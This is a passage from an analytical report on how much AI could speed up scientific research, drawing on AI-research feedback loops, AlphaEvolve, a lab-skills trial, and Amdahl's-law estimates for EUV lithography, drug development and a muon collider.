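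Even the 9 per cent is probably too high, since staff tend to overestimate the help they get and their own work is only one input to research. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which training efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, that would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent. But effort has probably more than tripled annually of late, given OpenAI's hundredfold rise in computing for coding tools, and that would push the threshold back up.

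Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger. They also warn that any acceleration could be temporary. If AI speeds up only some parts of model training, the other parts will come to take up most of the time, as in Amdahl's law. And companies may not be able to keep adding computing power if money or electricity runs short or local people object. In the first three months of 2026, developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects because of local opposition.

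Experiments in AI research can speed up in a way that drug trials can't, because better chips run the same calculation faster or more cheaply. Forethought estimates that the current kind of chip could still become 200 times more efficient. AI research is therefore a favourable test of whether faster thinking can make up for costly equipment. If faster thinking doesn't speed up AI research, it would be surprising if it sped up collider physics.

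### Mathematics and the laboratory bench

Mathematicians need no instrument beyond a computer. They can check a proof by reading it or, if they write it in a formal language, by running a program, so testing an idea that turns out to be wrong costs little. Cunningham and colleagues expect any acceleration to show up first in tasks like these, where a system can check its own work immediately.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and improve programs, has produced results that differ in how much computing it takes to check them. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a general method from 1969 takes. A mathematician can confirm that on a laptop. According to Whitfill and Wu, AlphaEvolve also found improvements that cut the training time of a large language model by 1 per cent, but confirming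 those requires running parts of the training process.

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do hands-on laboratory work. They gave 153 novices about eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks, using either the internet and leading language models or the internet alone. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the other group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could also be due to chance.

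The trial, published in 2026, showed that strong scores on written biology tests did not carry over to lab work at the time. People learn to handle cells by practice, and a novice who makes a mistake may have to wait days for new cells to grow. The trial used models from mid-2025, which later ones have far surpassed, and it provides little evidence about expert biologists, who might use the same advice much better. More recent models may give better advice, but that would not shorten the wait for cells to grow.

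### Three projects with instant thinking

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how faster thinking would have affected the large projects described earlier. The calculation depends on how each project's time was split between thinking and everything else. No records show this, so the figures below are assumptions based on known durations.

EUV lithography took 33 years, from Kinoshita's talk in 1986 to the first phones with EUV-made chips in 2019. Suppose eight of those years went to thinking and the other 25 to building and testing. For a drug, the table uses four years to find a candidate and the eight years of human trials in DiMasi's sample. All four years are counted as thinking, although part of that time is laboratory work. For the collider, the table uses the shorter version of the schedule for the proposed muon machine, as set out by its developers, with 14 years of technology development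 and demonstration, five years of preparation and nine years of construction. The five years of preparation are counted as thinking.

| Project | Total now | Thinking takes no time | Half of the experiments also avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 33 years | 25 years (1.3 times faster) | 12.5 years (2.6 times) |
| New drug | 12 years | 8 years (1.5 times) | 4 years (3 times) |
| Muon collider | 28 years | 23 years (1.2 times) | 16 years (1.75 times) |

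For EUV lithography and the collider, avoiding half of the experiments saves more time than making the thinking instant. For the drug, each saves four years. The EUV result depends heavily on the assumed split between thinking and experiments. If thinking had taken half of the 33 years, making it instant would have doubled the speed of the research, and also avoiding half of the experiments would have quadrupled it.

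Halving the number of experiments is more plausible for some projects than others. Better simulations of the tin plasma used in EUV lithography could have let Cymer skip some of its test cycles.

Choosing better drug candidates does not shorten the trials of successful drugs, so halving the eight years those trials take would require surrogate endpoints, overlapping phases or much faster recruitment.

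Better simulation could cut the number of prototypes the muon collider needs, but it would do less to shorten the nine years of construction. If the developers could skip every test and finish all the design work instantly, construction would still take nine years, so the project would be about three times as fast.
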